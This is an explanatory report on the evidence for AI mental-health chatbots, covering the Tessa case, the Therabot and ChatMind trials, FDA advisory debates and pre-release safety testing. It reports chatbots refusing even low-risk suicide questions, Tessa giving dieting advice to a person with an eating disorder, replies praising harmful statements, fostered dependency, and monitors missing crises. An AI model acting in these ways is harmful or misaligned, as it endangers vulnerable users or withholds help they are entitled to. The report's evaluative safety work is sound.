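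Some of the most specific evidence also comes from chatbots for eating disorders. ED ESSI is a scripted chatbot that offers a single 30-minute session to people waiting for treatment. Its developers designed it with health professionals and people who had recovered from an eating disorder, and tested it in a randomised trial, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025). Another scripted chatbot, JEM, teaches people in Australia and Canada about body image and eating disorders. An evaluation of JEM, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026), reports high satisfaction among users who answered a survey, and lists ED ESSI among the chatbots whose trials showed benefits. JEM's results cover changes within one session and have no comparison group, so they provide little evidence of lasting effects.

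A generative chatbot needs separate evidence. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* describes a test in which researchers put scripted questions to ChatGPT and Claude as ten invented adolescents aged 10 to 15, some just curious and others possibly ill. This kind of test can find harmful replies before release, but it can't show what a real teenager would do after reading one.

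### Tessa

Tessa shows how a tested psychoeducation tool can become an untested one. It grew out of Student Bodies, an online programme to prevent eating disorders that worked better when a person guided the participants. Human guides were too expensive for a large population, so the researchers rewrote the programme as an introduction and eight text conversations, delivered by a chatbot from X2AI, a company later called Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that Tessa was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Women whose screening survey suggested they already had one received information about treatment instead.

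The researchers wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, and some were bad. When the chatbot asked one user what made her feel good about herself, she answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends. It replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" because the researchers had expected a positive answer and prepared praise for it.

The team found such failures by reading the conversations. Over six months they reviewed up to 52,129 user comments, which took no more than 60 hours. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used an algorithm to detect whether a comment was positive or negative. From 10 March 2020 onward, after making many changes, they reviewed 26,305 of those comments and found only several minor errors.

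Tessa also did well in a randomised trial. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022) assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waitlist and followed them for six months. HMP Global Learning Network reported that concerns about weight and body image fell more in the chatbot group at three and six months. Because the comparison group was a waitlist, part of the benefit may have come simply from receiving attention.

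#### What changed

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, funded Tessa's development and offered the chatbot to the public. In 2022 Cass upgraded the software, adding what it called an enhanced question-and-answer feature, which used generative AI. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that the feature let Tessa produce answers nobody had written.

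In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and expand its use of Tessa. It later said these were separate decisions and that it had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

That May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which announced within 24 hours that it had taken Tessa down.

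| | Tessa in the trial | Tessa in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Written in advance | Written replies, plus answers from a generative model |
| Users | Women who had screened as high-risk | Anyone who opened it, including people with an eating disorder |
| Role | A prevention programme | A public resource that NEDA promoted while closing its helpline |

The trial therefore offered no assurance about the product that Maxwell used. Both the software and its users had changed.

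Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023 and that Cass had dealt with it at once, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, Cass had a warning that the new feature was unsafe but treated it as a single bad answer.

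Generative AI may not explain every complaint about Tessa. In October 2022, another eating-disorder organisation showed NEDA a conversation in which Tessa urged a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team wrote it. Either way, people with an eating disorder could have seen it for months.

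*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the early version contained an AI algorithm. It cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence, but that reply was scripted, and Chan and colleagues list the algorithm among their remedies for such mistakes. Sorting a user's comment as positive or negative is also much less risky than writing a new answer about dieting.

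Scripted psychoeducation is a good candidate for early release if specialists in the condition approve every reply and someone continues to read a sample of the conversations. The Tessa team's 60 hours suggest that this workload is manageable. The contract should bar the supplier from changing how the software produces replies without the client's written approval, and a switch to generated answers should count as a new product. A generative version could start with answers drawn from approved text on a few topics, and should exclude weight, medication and self-harm until the developer has tested those topics separately.

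### Breathing and coping exercises

These tools guide someone through slow breathing, muscle relaxation or focusing on their surroundings. The AI might just choose the exercise, or it might also talk the person through it. Wysa's referral assistant only chooses mindfulness exercises, which it uses to keep people engaged while they complete their NHS referral.

Discomfort from an exercise is easy to notice and reverse, so the greater danger is that the person needed something else. A person with chest pain may assume it is panic and spend ten minutes breathing slowly when they should be calling an ambulance. A suicidal person may ask for help and get a relaxation track. Nobody would catch either mistake if the app records only that the exercise was completed.

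There is little direct evidence on AI-guided exercises. Trials usually test whole chatbots, so a good result would not show that a breathing exercise was responsible. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025), a randomised trial from Hong Kong, is one example. The prototype that matched exercises to people's distress came from a survey of whether the idea was feasible and acceptable, which cannot show that the matching was safe.

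The main argument for early release is that the software has little to do. A clinician can read forty exercises in an afternoon and remove any that might be unsuitable for someone with, say, a breathing disorder. The app should show emergency and crisis contacts on every screen, not only when the AI detects a problem, and should tell people with chest pain to seek medical help. If the AI also asks why the user is anxious and discusses the answer, it is providing emotional support and must meet the stricter conditions for that use.

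### Mood tracking and journaling

A mood tracker records how someone feels and shows the pattern over time. If it only draws a graph, it can hardly give bad advice, though it may worry the user or miss the meaning of a sudden drop. A journal may use AI to comment on what the user writes, and those comments can encourage something harmful.

Tessa's early conversations, which included what were in effect journal prompts, show how easily this happens. The chatbot once asked users to write about when they had felt best about their bodies. One answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The scripted reply said it was "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident and that the chatbot would help her feel that way more often. A reviewer who had not seen her answer would find nothing wrong with the reply.

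The outcome data are encouraging but weak. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health reported in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that patients who used the company's chatbot at a New Jersey health provider completed routine symptom questionnaires 85% of the time, and that their depression and anxiety scores fell by a full severity category in eight weeks. She calls the data early and mentions no comparison group for the symptom scores. The completion rate is more useful for judging a symptom tracker, because a tracker is little use if people stop filling it in.

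Shankar and colleagues describe MindfulDiary, a journal with a dashboard for the user's clinician. MindfulDiary improved clinicians' empathy, but its results do not transfer to a journal that nobody else reads.

A tracker without written replies can reasonably be released before trial evidence exists, provided it protects the data and does not present a graph as a diagnosis. For a journal that replies, neutral scripted comments are safer than praise, as the Tessa team learned. The developer should also test how the journal responds to suicidal entries, and the journal should tell users plainly that no person is reading. A generative journal that will discuss any entry at length should be classed as an emotional support tool, even if its maker calls it a journal.

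### Homework between therapy sessions

A homework coach reminds patients of the exercises their therapist set, answers questions and comments on their worksheets. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who contributed to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, describes a version that also writes summaries for the therapist or flags parts of the conversation.

One likely failure is that the coach does the patient's work. If it suggests a more balanced thought and the patient copies it onto the worksheet, the therapist may believe the patient has learned the skill. A few questions in the next session would usually reveal the problem. It is much more serious if a patient who believes the therapist reads every message tells the coach on Monday that they feel suicidal, and the therapist doesn't open the summary until Friday.

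In Shankar and colleagues' review, 18 of the 27 studies reported that positioning the chatbot as an addition to a clinician's care helped its adoption. This does not show whether patients do better with an AI homework coach than with a paper worksheet, and the review does not present any of its three randomised trials as a test of homework coaching. Student Bodies, where human guidance and encouragement improved results, offers some indirect support, but more for the therapist's role than for the AI's.

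Early release of the coach is defensible where the law allows it, because a therapist supervises it. The therapist should read the patient's own words as well as the AI's summary, since a summary can omit something important. Patients need to know when someone will read their messages and whom to contact before then. The coach should stick to the assigned exercises and leave any change of treatment to the therapist.

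### Open-ended emotional support

In this use, a person tells the AI about a bad day, a break-up or a feeling they can't explain, and it replies with sympathy and questions. The conversation has no lesson to complete and no set end. Researchers and companies disagree about this use more than any other on the list.

Ni and Jia group emotional assistance with psychoeducation and peer support, which they describe as low-intensity services that do not formally claim to be therapy. Shankar and colleagues put wellness support in the tier that needs the least supervision. This seems reasonable at first glance, because a sympathetic reply involves no diagnosis or treatment plan, and people comfort one another without a licence.

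But intensity measures how much help a service provides, not how much harm it can do. A weekly course of CBT is more intensive than a chat about loneliness, but it has a plan and an end, while the chat can continue every night for a year.

The harms in Shankar and colleagues' own review come largely from conversations of this kind. Eleven of the 27 studies reported emotional dependency. In one, some users of the companion chatbot Replika gave up sleep, meals and human company to spend time with it. In another, 13% of students said that a chatbot had displaced some of their human relationships. Twenty-one of the 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection. These are counts of studies, not of affected users, and the review mixed companions, general-purpose chatbots and purpose-built ones, but the findings are still hard to reconcile with minimal supervision.

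The review also gives the best reasons to want such a tool. Young cancer patients used one chatbot only at night, for anxieties that the daytime services did not address. Autistic people, LGBTQ+ people and survivors of abuse particularly valued being able to talk without being judged. If the chatbot had been withdrawn, some of these users might have had nobody to talk to at that hour.

The same features can therefore produce both the benefit and the harm. A chatbot that is always available can help someone through a bad night, but it can also make it easier to avoid calling a friend. Horvitz warns of a "mirage of mind", in which users believe that a fluent system remembers and cares about them. That belief may be part of why the conversation comforts them, so removing it completely might make the chatbot less helpful.

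Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different stretches of time. A single conversation usually looks kind and sensible. The worst plausible outcome develops over months, as a person becomes more isolated and more depressed while feeling that they are getting help. The company may see only a loyal customer, and satisfaction scores would make the problem look like a success.

A study that could settle the question would follow people for many months, compare them with similar people who did not have the chatbot, and measure time with friends and use of professional care as well as mood. Surveys of existing users cannot settle it, because lonely people may be more likely to start using a companion chatbot.

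On present evidence, open-ended emotional support does not meet the definition of a low-risk use, because its most serious failures are neither noticeable nor reliably reversible. A narrower version might meet it. For example, a university counselling service could offer its adult students a ten-minute evening check-in that has no persona, encourages them to contact people they know, and refers anyone who seems to be getting worse to a counsellor on duty. The service could limit the first release to a few hundred students and interview those who use it most, since they are the most likely to have become dependent on it.

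## What clinical trials of AI therapy have shown

Most randomised trials of mental-health chatbots test treatment rather than the lower-risk uses that are being released first. They suggest that a chatbot can reduce depressive symptoms over a few weeks. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, and the trials are too small and short to show much about serious harm.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat people with CBT techniques. Nicholas Jacobson presented the project to the FDA's advisers in November 2025. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, he said that early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. His team then trained the model on conversations that experts had written.

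*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waitlist. They measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

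| Symptoms | Average change with Therabot at eight weeks | Average change on the waitlist at eight weeks | Effect size across both time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.9 points | −4.2 points | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | −3.2 points | −1.1 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Weight concerns | −10.2 points | −3.7 points | 0.63–0.82 |

Each row uses a different questionnaire, so the rows can be compared by effect size but not by points. An effect size, or *d*, is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so these are large effects.

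Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average reduction of 51% in depression symptoms, the figure that Reason quoted. That percentage compares Therabot users' scores with their own scores at the start. The waitlist group's scores fell by more than half as much without the chatbot, so the 51% reduction can't all be attributed to Therabot. Dartmouth also describes the third group as people diagnosed with an eating disorder, but the trial classified them as being at high risk of one.

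The result applies to Therabot, not to chatbots in general. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports the researchers' point that companion chatbots can be very engaging even if they haven't been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

### The staff who read the messages

Jacobson told the advisers that a classifier screened Therabot's conversations for signs of a crisis and offered users ways to get help, while people reviewed every message in near real time and carried out risk assessments when necessary. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The corrections came after the reply had gone out, so the user might already have read it.

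The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team of staff. Their 28 interventions probably don't explain much of the average improvement among 106 users, but they may explain why nobody came to serious harm from a particular conversation. If a company released the same chatbot to 100,000 similar people, staff would intervene about 26,000 times at the same rate. Without staff, only the classifier could catch dangerous messages, and nobody would correct bad advice.

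Software might take over some of the reading of therapy conversations. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a separate AI monitor called ASTRA on 100 invented therapy conversations written by clinicians. It recognised every conversation in which the user hinted at self-harm, including the subtle ones. It found only 17 of the 23 conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to thoughts of self-harm, though it raised no false alarms in that category.

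These results are promising for a second check, but they don't justify removing the staff. Human reviewers are there to catch failures like the six that were missed. ASTRA also rated whole conversations, whereas a monitor in a released product would have to act during the conversation. Real users may express themselves less clearly than clinicians writing examples.

### Later trials

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most informative comparisons, although it was only a pilot. The participants were 147 English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. A second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled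 in questionnaires. Each chatbot group had nine sessions during the three-week trial.

Both chatbots reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 compared with questionnaires alone, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale that also measures how much depression interferes with daily life. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

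This doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The researchers planned for at least 26 people per group, enough to detect only a very large effect, and reliably detecting a modest difference of 0.3 would take about 175 per group. Still, the results don't support a developer's claim that a purpose-built chatbot treats people better than the free one they already have. ChatMind users were also less likely to complete every session (17 of 44, compared with 38 of 60 ChatGPT users).

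Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents or adverse events, but with 104 chatbot users, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. The trial also excluded people in psychiatric treatment and relied on ChatGPT's safeguards to protect the chatbot users, so it was poorly suited to detecting serious harm.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a trial of Woebot, an older CBT chatbot. Researchers randomly gave 160 adults either the usual scripted version or one with generative features, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. Both groups got a friendly chatbot with the same programme, so the comparison is a good way to find out what the generative features add. But the trial lasted only two weeks, with no follow-up, and only 81 people used the generative version. It could reveal common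 problems, but not dependence that develops over months.

Some trials measure engagement rather than recovery. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generative AI makes people engage more with CBT. The team includes staff of Limbic, which makes the referral chatbot. Engagement matters because many people abandon mental-health apps, but the FDA's advisers warned that its relationship to clinical outcomes may not be well understood. Someone may use a chatbot more because it helps or because they are getting worse.

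Pooled results show the same difference between depression and anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), a meta-analysis, combined ten studies of depression (1,301 participants) and eight of anxiety (1,161 participants). The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, though results varied considerably between studies. For anxiety, the effect was 0.03, and the confidence interval excluded an average benefit above about 0.15. Therabot's result for anxiety is therefore unusual, and another team should try to reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

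| Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot and a waitlist (Heinz and colleagues) | 0.85–0.90 | 0.79–0.84 |
| ChatMind and questionnaires only (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.37, not significant |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.27, not significant |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
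| CBT chatbots and control groups (2026 meta-analysis) | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |

It is unclear how much generative AI improves on older chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot, in which students used Woebot for two weeks. Their depression scores improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than those of students who received only information. Kuta and colleagues found almost the same effect for generative chatbots, although the participants and control groups were different. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies have compared the two types directly.

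### How a waitlist inflates an effect

Suppose researchers recruit people whose PHQ-9 scores average 16 and divide them into three groups. After eight weeks, the waitlist group averages 13 because some people improved on their own. The group that used a friendly chatbot that talks only about hobbies averages 11, and the group that used the therapy chatbot averages 9.

People using the therapy chatbot improve by 4 points more than people on the waitlist, but only 2 points more than people using the hobby chatbot. The other 2 points come from having something pleasant to use and expecting it to help. If scores have a standard deviation of 6, the same therapy chatbot has an effect size of 0.67 compared with the waitlist and 0.33 compared with the hobby chatbot.

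Detecting the smaller effect is also more expensive. A trial needs about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with roughly 35 for the larger effect. The team also has to build and run the second chatbot.

A waitlist may even make the comparison group do worse than it otherwise would, because someone who expects a new app in eight weeks may put off looking for a therapist. Kuta and colleagues promised everyone access to ChatMind after the trial, so their questionnaire-only group was in effect a waitlist. They also asked that group not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. That made the comparison cleaner, but in ordinary life some of those people would have used ChatGPT for such help.

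Therabot may still work. Its users' depression scores improved by 3.7 points more than the waitlist group's, but a waitlist comparison cannot show how much of that came from CBT and how much from attention and hope. Regulators should care about the difference even though patients might not, because if attention accounts for most of the benefit, a much simpler and safer product might provide it.

The sham or active control that the FDA describes is harder to design for a chatbot than for a pill. A sympathetic conversation about hobbies may help a lonely person, so researchers have to decide in advance which parts of a conversation count as treatment.

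### Changes to the model after a trial

A chatbot's model may change after a trial, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. Kuta and colleagues ran their trial between late 2024 and early 2025 and published it in April 2026. The model also varied during the trial. The ChatGPT group mostly talked to GPT-4o, but the app switched participants to a smaller version when they reached their message limit.

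An update can change how readily a chatbot agrees with the user, how it responds to a hint of suicide or how long it keeps a conversation going. It may improve the average reply while making rare ones more dangerous. Running a new trial for every version is not feasible if a trial takes a year and updates arrive every few months, but it is also risky to assume that an update changed nothing important. That assumption made Tessa's trial seem relevant to the chatbot that gave dieting advice.

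The FDA already lets companies get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it intends to make, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make them without a new application. For generative AI, the FDA says it would look at how specific the plan is, what limits it sets on automatic updates and how the company will track performance. Such a plan is better suited to fixing a known fault than to switching to a new underlying model, because the company may not be able to describe the effects of the switch beforehand.

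Speakers at the November 2025 meeting disagreed about who should check the updates. Jacobson wanted developers to test continuously and the FDA to audit their methods. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen insisted that the FDA examine changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation, because he thought the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested separate trials for any new therapeutic strategy. Her suggestion is a workable compromise, because a company could retest its safety features after a routine update but run a new trial if the chatbot's therapeutic approach changes.

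### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The advisers asked for much more from the imagined prescription chatbot than the published trials have provided. The meeting's minutes and the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) record their requests.

They wanted stronger comparison groups than waitlists, and participants who resemble real patients, with few exclusions. They also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning, such as working or seeing friends. Kuta and colleagues' results support measuring these other outcomes, since the benefit on the PHQ-9 did not clearly extend to the scale that covers daily life.

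Another request was for false-negative rates, the share of dangerous situations that a system misses. If 50 participants disclose suicidal thoughts and the chatbot recognises 45 of them, its false-negative rate is 10%. But a trial that counts only the chatbot's alerts would record 45 successes and no failures. To find the other five, somebody has to read the conversations or interview the participants.

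The advisers also asked for high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period, particularly for a chatbot sold without a prescription. They suggested that these trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. No trial described here shows this. Such a trial would be hard to run ethically because researchers would have to leave some users unsupervised to learn whether supervision is necessary. The advisers proposed starting with clinician oversight and proceeding in steps, which is a sensible response to this problem.

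Some of these demands conflict. Including suicidal people makes a trial more realistic but more dangerous. Running a trial for longer makes it more likely that the model will be replaced before the trial ends. Arean mentioned stepped-wedge trials, in which clinics start using a product at different times. Researchers can compare clinics that have it with those still waiting, and every clinic eventually gets it. This makes recruitment easier but does not solve the attention problem, since the comparison clinics still have no chatbot.

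Seven months after the Therabot trial's results appeared, Brooke Trainum, who works on practice policy at the American Psychiatric Association, told the committee that no high-quality evidence showed that generative AI can deliver mental-health treatment. That is a harsh judgment of a randomised trial that found large effects, but it is easier to defend if "deliver" means providing treatment without staff reading every message.

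### The planned guidance on evidence

The FDA has no guidance that turns the advisers' requests into specific expectations for developers. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a planned document on clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatment devices as "Under Construction," which means the agency will develop it as resources permit. That list ranks below an A-list of priorities and a B-list of documents the FDA hopes to publish. In the previous fiscal year the agency published ten documents from its A-list and only one from its B-list, so the planned document is unlikely to appear soon.

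Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs until September 2027, include drafting guidance on generative AI. This is the only new draft among the top priorities, so the mental-health document is not one of them.

The August 2026 discussion paper gives some indication of what the general guidance might say. According to the FDA, it proposes assessing a generative device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with clinical confirmation that the device performs as intended. For therapy, much depends on what counts as confirmation, because a few weeks of supervised use would be much easier to arrange than the long, independent trials the advisers wanted.

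### What the trials imply for low-risk uses

Of these trials, the one by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to testing a wellness product, because its participants were not in psychiatric treatment and some came from a mood-tracking and meditation app. It suggests that a few weeks of conversation may modestly lift the mood of such people. But the participants had therapy-style sessions, so the result does not show that a journal or a breathing exercise would do the same. The trial by McFadyen and colleagues is relevant to whether patients will use a homework-coaching tool, but not to whether they will recover.

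Developers should not use Therabot's benefits to advertise a milder product. A journaling app that borrows its techniques would have different software and different users, and probably nobody reading the messages. The trial's safety record is more useful to the app's developer. If people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts during a trial, knowing that researchers are involved, some will tell a journaling app too.

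The advisers were more comfortable with chatbots for mild symptoms than with chatbots for moderate or severe depression. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told them that self-guided tools work for untreated people with mild to moderate depression and anxiety. John Torous objected that many of the underlying studies used waitlists or inactive controls, and she agreed that the concern was valid. A product that claims to treat a disorder needs a trial even if the disorder is mild.

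For the other low-risk uses, a symptom trial would often measure the wrong thing. For example, the developer of a booking assistant needs to know how often it sends someone to the wrong service, and can test that before any patient uses it.

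## Testing a product before release

A developer can learn a lot about a chatbot's safety before release by testing it in difficult conversations without patients. The developer lists what could go wrong, writes scenarios with clinicians, runs long conversations between the chatbot and simulated users, asks experts to rate the replies, checks what happens when someone is in danger, and repeats the tests whenever the model changes. These tests show how the chatbot behaves but not whether users get better, and they reveal least about harms that take months to develop.

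### Hazards and scenarios

Testers usually find only the failures they look for, so testing starts with a list of hazards. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI describes how it first maps types of potential harm, then turns them into detailed guides to good and bad replies. Even a careful list can miss hazards. Szoke and colleagues started with eight categories of risky behaviour when they tested ASTRA, their automated monitor. In the first 50 invented conversations, a human rater noticed possible harm to minors, which the instructions did not cover.

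The developer should decide what counts as a failure before running any tests, because a bad reply is easy to excuse afterwards. For the mood journal, failures might include missing a suicidal entry, praising something harmful, reassuring someone whose illness reassurance makes worse, and becoming a substitute for friends.

Clinicians then turn each hazard into scenarios. Szoke and colleagues asked their clinicians to make half of the risky behaviour subtle, such as a user calling life pointless, and to include some conversations with no risk. The harmless conversations matter because a chatbot can look safe by refusing to engage. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Slingshot's chatbot Ash with six general-purpose models on 30 questions about suicide. Most of the research team works for Slingshot. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians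 had rated high-risk, but it also answered the lowest-risk questions only 5% of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 always answered them.

Developers can also use published tests. *VERA-MH* (2026) presents an open-source test that clinicians, suicide-prevention experts and AI developers designed together. It deliberately covers only suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot that passes may still respond badly to an eating disorder. Some older tests have become too easy to help a developer choose between models. All seven systems that Stamatis and colleagues compared scored close to 100% on two of them.

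### Simulated users

Many failures develop over a conversation, so testers also use a second language model to play a patient. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built 15 patient personas with alcohol use disorder, combining five types of the disorder with three levels of readiness to change. After each message, the simulated patient updates its scores for ten feelings and beliefs, such as hopelessness, and then gives a reply that fits them. Between sessions, the model generates the events of the patient's week, including any relapse, self-harm or decision to quit.

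The team tested ChatGPT with minimal instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing (a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change), and Character.AI's "Psychologist". For comparison, some simulated patients read a US government booklet about drinking, and others talked to an AI instructed to be cruel. The team planned 30 courses of four weekly sessions for each of the six conditions, a total of 720 sessions. Only 369 took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

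| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, therapy instructions | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, therapy instructions | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Telling ChatGPT to act like a trained counsellor increased its total adverse outcomes from 217 to 362. This is the most useful result, because a developer might have assumed that such instructions could only help. The suicide counts are too small to rank the systems.

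Four of the booklet's 30 simulated readers died by suicide within four weeks, far more than a clinic would expect after handing out a leaflet. The simulation probably exaggerates how badly patients do, so it is better for comparing chatbots and finding bad conversations than for predicting how many people a product will harm. Comparisons can also mislead, since the cruel AI recorded fewer self-harm crises than the others because every patient left it after one session.

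Simulated patients also don't always sound like real ones. Nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use gave them an average realism rating of 3.77 out of 5, and one compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie". Newer simulations may do better. *SimAI* (2026) links a simulated patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviours in a network, so one can trigger another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed its patients and rated them more authentic than those of competing systems.

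### Expert ratings

Somebody has to judge the replies. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Over seven messages, each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The participants put the messages into their own words and marked 829 replies from one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, on whether it:

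- named the risk
- showed empathy
- encouraged the person to seek help
- gave a specific resource, such as a crisis line
- invited the person to keep talking

The model nearly always showed empathy, but it gave a specific resource only 41% of the time and invited the client to continue only 14% of the time. These invitations became less likely as the client disclosed more, and by the seventh message they were only 16% as likely as at the first. Shah and colleagues had used the same five questions to assess 180 replies from six models, but they opened a new conversation after every reply, so they could not have seen this decline.

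Judd and colleagues worry that users will feel abandoned when they reveal the most. That is plausible, but the study did not measure real users' reactions. Some clinicians might also prefer an unsupervised chatbot to hand the conversation over quickly. The percentages apply to one older model, but other developers should still test whether their chatbots withdraw, because sympathetic phrases can make withdrawal hard to notice in a transcript.

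OpenAI reports that its clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time, so a developer that relies on one sympathetic psychologist could pass a product that another would fail. It is safer to use several raters, including some from outside the company, and to investigate any reply that even one of them considers dangerous.

Automated raters can cover far more conversations. *VERA-MH* uses a language model to score chatbots against a guide that clinicians helped write. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared its scores with clinicians' scores and supports its reliability, but cautions against using it as a certification or a substitute for human oversight. ASTRA made at least one mistake in 22 of its 100 test conversations, including nine with a mistake in the categories for harm to oneself or others. Automated raters are therefore useful for sorting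 thousands of transcripts, provided that clinicians read the serious ones and a random sample of the rest.

### Escalation from start to finish

A chatbot can recognise danger and still do nothing useful about it. Steenstra and colleagues checked whether chatbots took four steps: asking about the danger, helping to reduce it, directing the person to emergency services, and alerting a human supervisor if there was one. Their therapy instructions made ChatGPT ask about danger more often, but did not significantly change how often it tried to reduce the danger.

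Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer that operates alongside a chatbot. Nearly all of the team works for the digital-health company Sword Health. The layer works in three stages:

- A small classifier reads each message together with the earlier conversation and flags possible harm to the user or to others.
- A larger model checks the flagged messages and rules out figures of speech and past events that pose no current risk.
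- If the risk is confirmed, the layer gives the chatbot instructions on how to respond. When a message is ambiguous, the chatbot asks for clarification first.

Five psychologists judged 662 synthetic conversations based on real accounts of mental-health problems. The layer raised the estimated share of proper responses from 63% to 89% for a version of GPT-5 and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. It flagged 92% of the risky conversations (a sensitivity of 0.92) and did not flag 85% of the safe ones (a specificity of 0.85). It flagged only 57% of the risky individual messages, so it often missed some of the dangerous points in a conversation even when it flagged the conversation as a whole.

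These tests check only the chatbot's reply, while an end-to-end test also checks whether the person could then get help. The journal's developer should check that the crisis number is right for the user's country and that the link works on an old phone. The homework coach's developer could send a fake suicidal message on a Friday night and record when the therapist reads it.

The closest evidence from real use is Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot still gave crisis resources, which is a good reason to have two layers of protection. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

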